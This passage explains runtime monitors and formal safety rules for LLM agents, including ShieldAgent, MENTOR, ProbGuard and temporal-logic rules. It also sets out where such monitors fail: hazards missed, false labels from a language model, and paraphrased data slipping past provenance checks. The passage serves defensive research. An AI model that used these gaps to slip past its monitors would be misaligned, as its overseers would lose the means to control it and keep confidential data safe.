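For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped all hazardous tasks in ten categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet. This protects a laptop and permits watering a houseplant, but it also forbids pouring onto any harmless object the designer forgot to list.

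For self-driving cars, the rules produced full compliance in all eight tested scenarios. One rule changes the planned distances when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, regardless of speed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, so if the vehicle ahead is stationary, this rule alone would trigger too late. The driving software may already have braked for other reasons, but the rule's condition only specifies that an obstacle is near and doesn't identify the last state from which the car can avoid it.

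### Specifications written by language models

A language model can also write the rules. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, a description of each agent and its tools, along with some example rules. The generated rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in 5 of the 8 driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper's abstract reports a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71.0 per cent, so few alarms were false but nearly three in ten hazards went undetected. A table in the paper instead gives 95.6 per cent as the share of hazards stopped, which conflicts with the abstract's recall figure. Newer models may do better, but generated specifications should be judged by the hazards they miss as well as by their false alarms.

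*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from existing policy documents, such as company handbooks and government regulations. GPT-4o extracts individual policies, translates them into temporal logic, splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. Human experts can review the result. When the protected agent acts, *ShieldAgent* retrieves the relevant rules and uses other models and tools to determine which of their conditions are true.

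Because some extracted rules may be wrong, Chen and colleagues give each rule a weight learned from examples. The program compares the probability of the situation with and without the action and permits the action if the difference exceeds a threshold. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets other considerations outweigh a violated rule. A safety automaton doesn't allow this, because once a run contains a bad prefix, no continuation can make it safe.

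*ShieldAgent* correctly classified about 91 per cent of recorded runs of agents using websites, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent. It took over 30 seconds per run, about half as long as an earlier guard that also used a language model. In a separate test, the guard gave agents feedback as they worked. Among completed tasks, compliance with policy rose in all six web environments, for example from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab, a site for managing software, and from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a map site. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still involved a violation, so recognising violations in recordings is evidently easier than getting a working agent to avoid them.

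### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Many harms result from a sequence of calls that are harmless one by one. An agent may read a confidential file and may send an email to a customer, but it should not do the second with the contents of the first. A simple rule is

$$G(\mathit{read} \to G\,\neg\mathit{send}),$$

where *read* means reading the confidential file and *send* means sending a message outside the company. Its automaton has to remember only whether the agent has read the file.

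Most current defences have little memory of this kind. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) says that typical rules check the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. *AgentLTL* (2026) similarly objects that systems such as *AgentSpec* provide limited reasoning over several steps. *AgentSpec*'s formal definition allows a condition to refer to the whole trajectory, so a user could program the memory by hand, but the language has no temporal operators. *AgentLTL* adds them and applies the same specification to recorded runs and live agents. Its designers write rules directly about tools and their arguments, which avoids errors in translating from natural language.

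The rule about the confidential file is crude because it forbids even harmless messages once the file has been read. A better rule would forbid only messages that contain data from the file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a logic that can express conditions on individual pieces of data. But the monitor then needs a reliable record of each piece's provenance, meaning where it came from. If the agent paraphrases the file before sending it, comparing the texts may not reveal a match. The paper concludes that enforcing rules about the past requires reliable provenance and test environments that record the necessary information.

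*MENTOR* (2026) checks the order of calls and the permitted values of their arguments. It can require one call before another and prevent the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. When it blocks a call, it returns a message that identifies what is missing or suggests corrected arguments. Its rule checks are deterministic, but the user's request and some tool outputs are in ordinary language, so a language model must first turn them into labels. If that model labels "the customer has not consented" as consent, the system will correctly apply its rules to a false label.

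### Looking ahead without a model

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent's trace complies with the specification, it still complies after the next tool call. A logical solver checks each proposed call, and if the language model finds no compliant call after a fixed number of attempts, the system returns an error. This method resembles a filter that checks only the next label, which is enough when stopping is always safe, as in the maze where the robot can stand still.

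Stopping is not always safe. Suppose a company must notify a customer within a day of closing an account, and the notification service is about to shut down for a week. Closing the account breaks no rule yet, so a check on that call alone would allow it. Once the account is closed, the agent can't meet the deadline whatever it does. To forbid the call in time, the system would need information about the shutdown, which the rules do not contain.

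*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to anticipate such situations from experience. It represents the agent's situation as a symbolic state and learns the probabilities of moving between states. The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP but without choices. *ProbGuard* uses this chain to estimate the risk of a later violation and can intervene before one occurs. Its experiments with household robots and self-driving cars indicate that this can improve safety while preserving task performance. The estimate assumes that the agent keeps its present policy, so it does not show whether the agent could still avoid a violation by acting differently. If the language model or its instructions change, the learned probabilities may no longer apply. Two situations that share a symbolic state also receive the same estimate, even if only one is dangerous.
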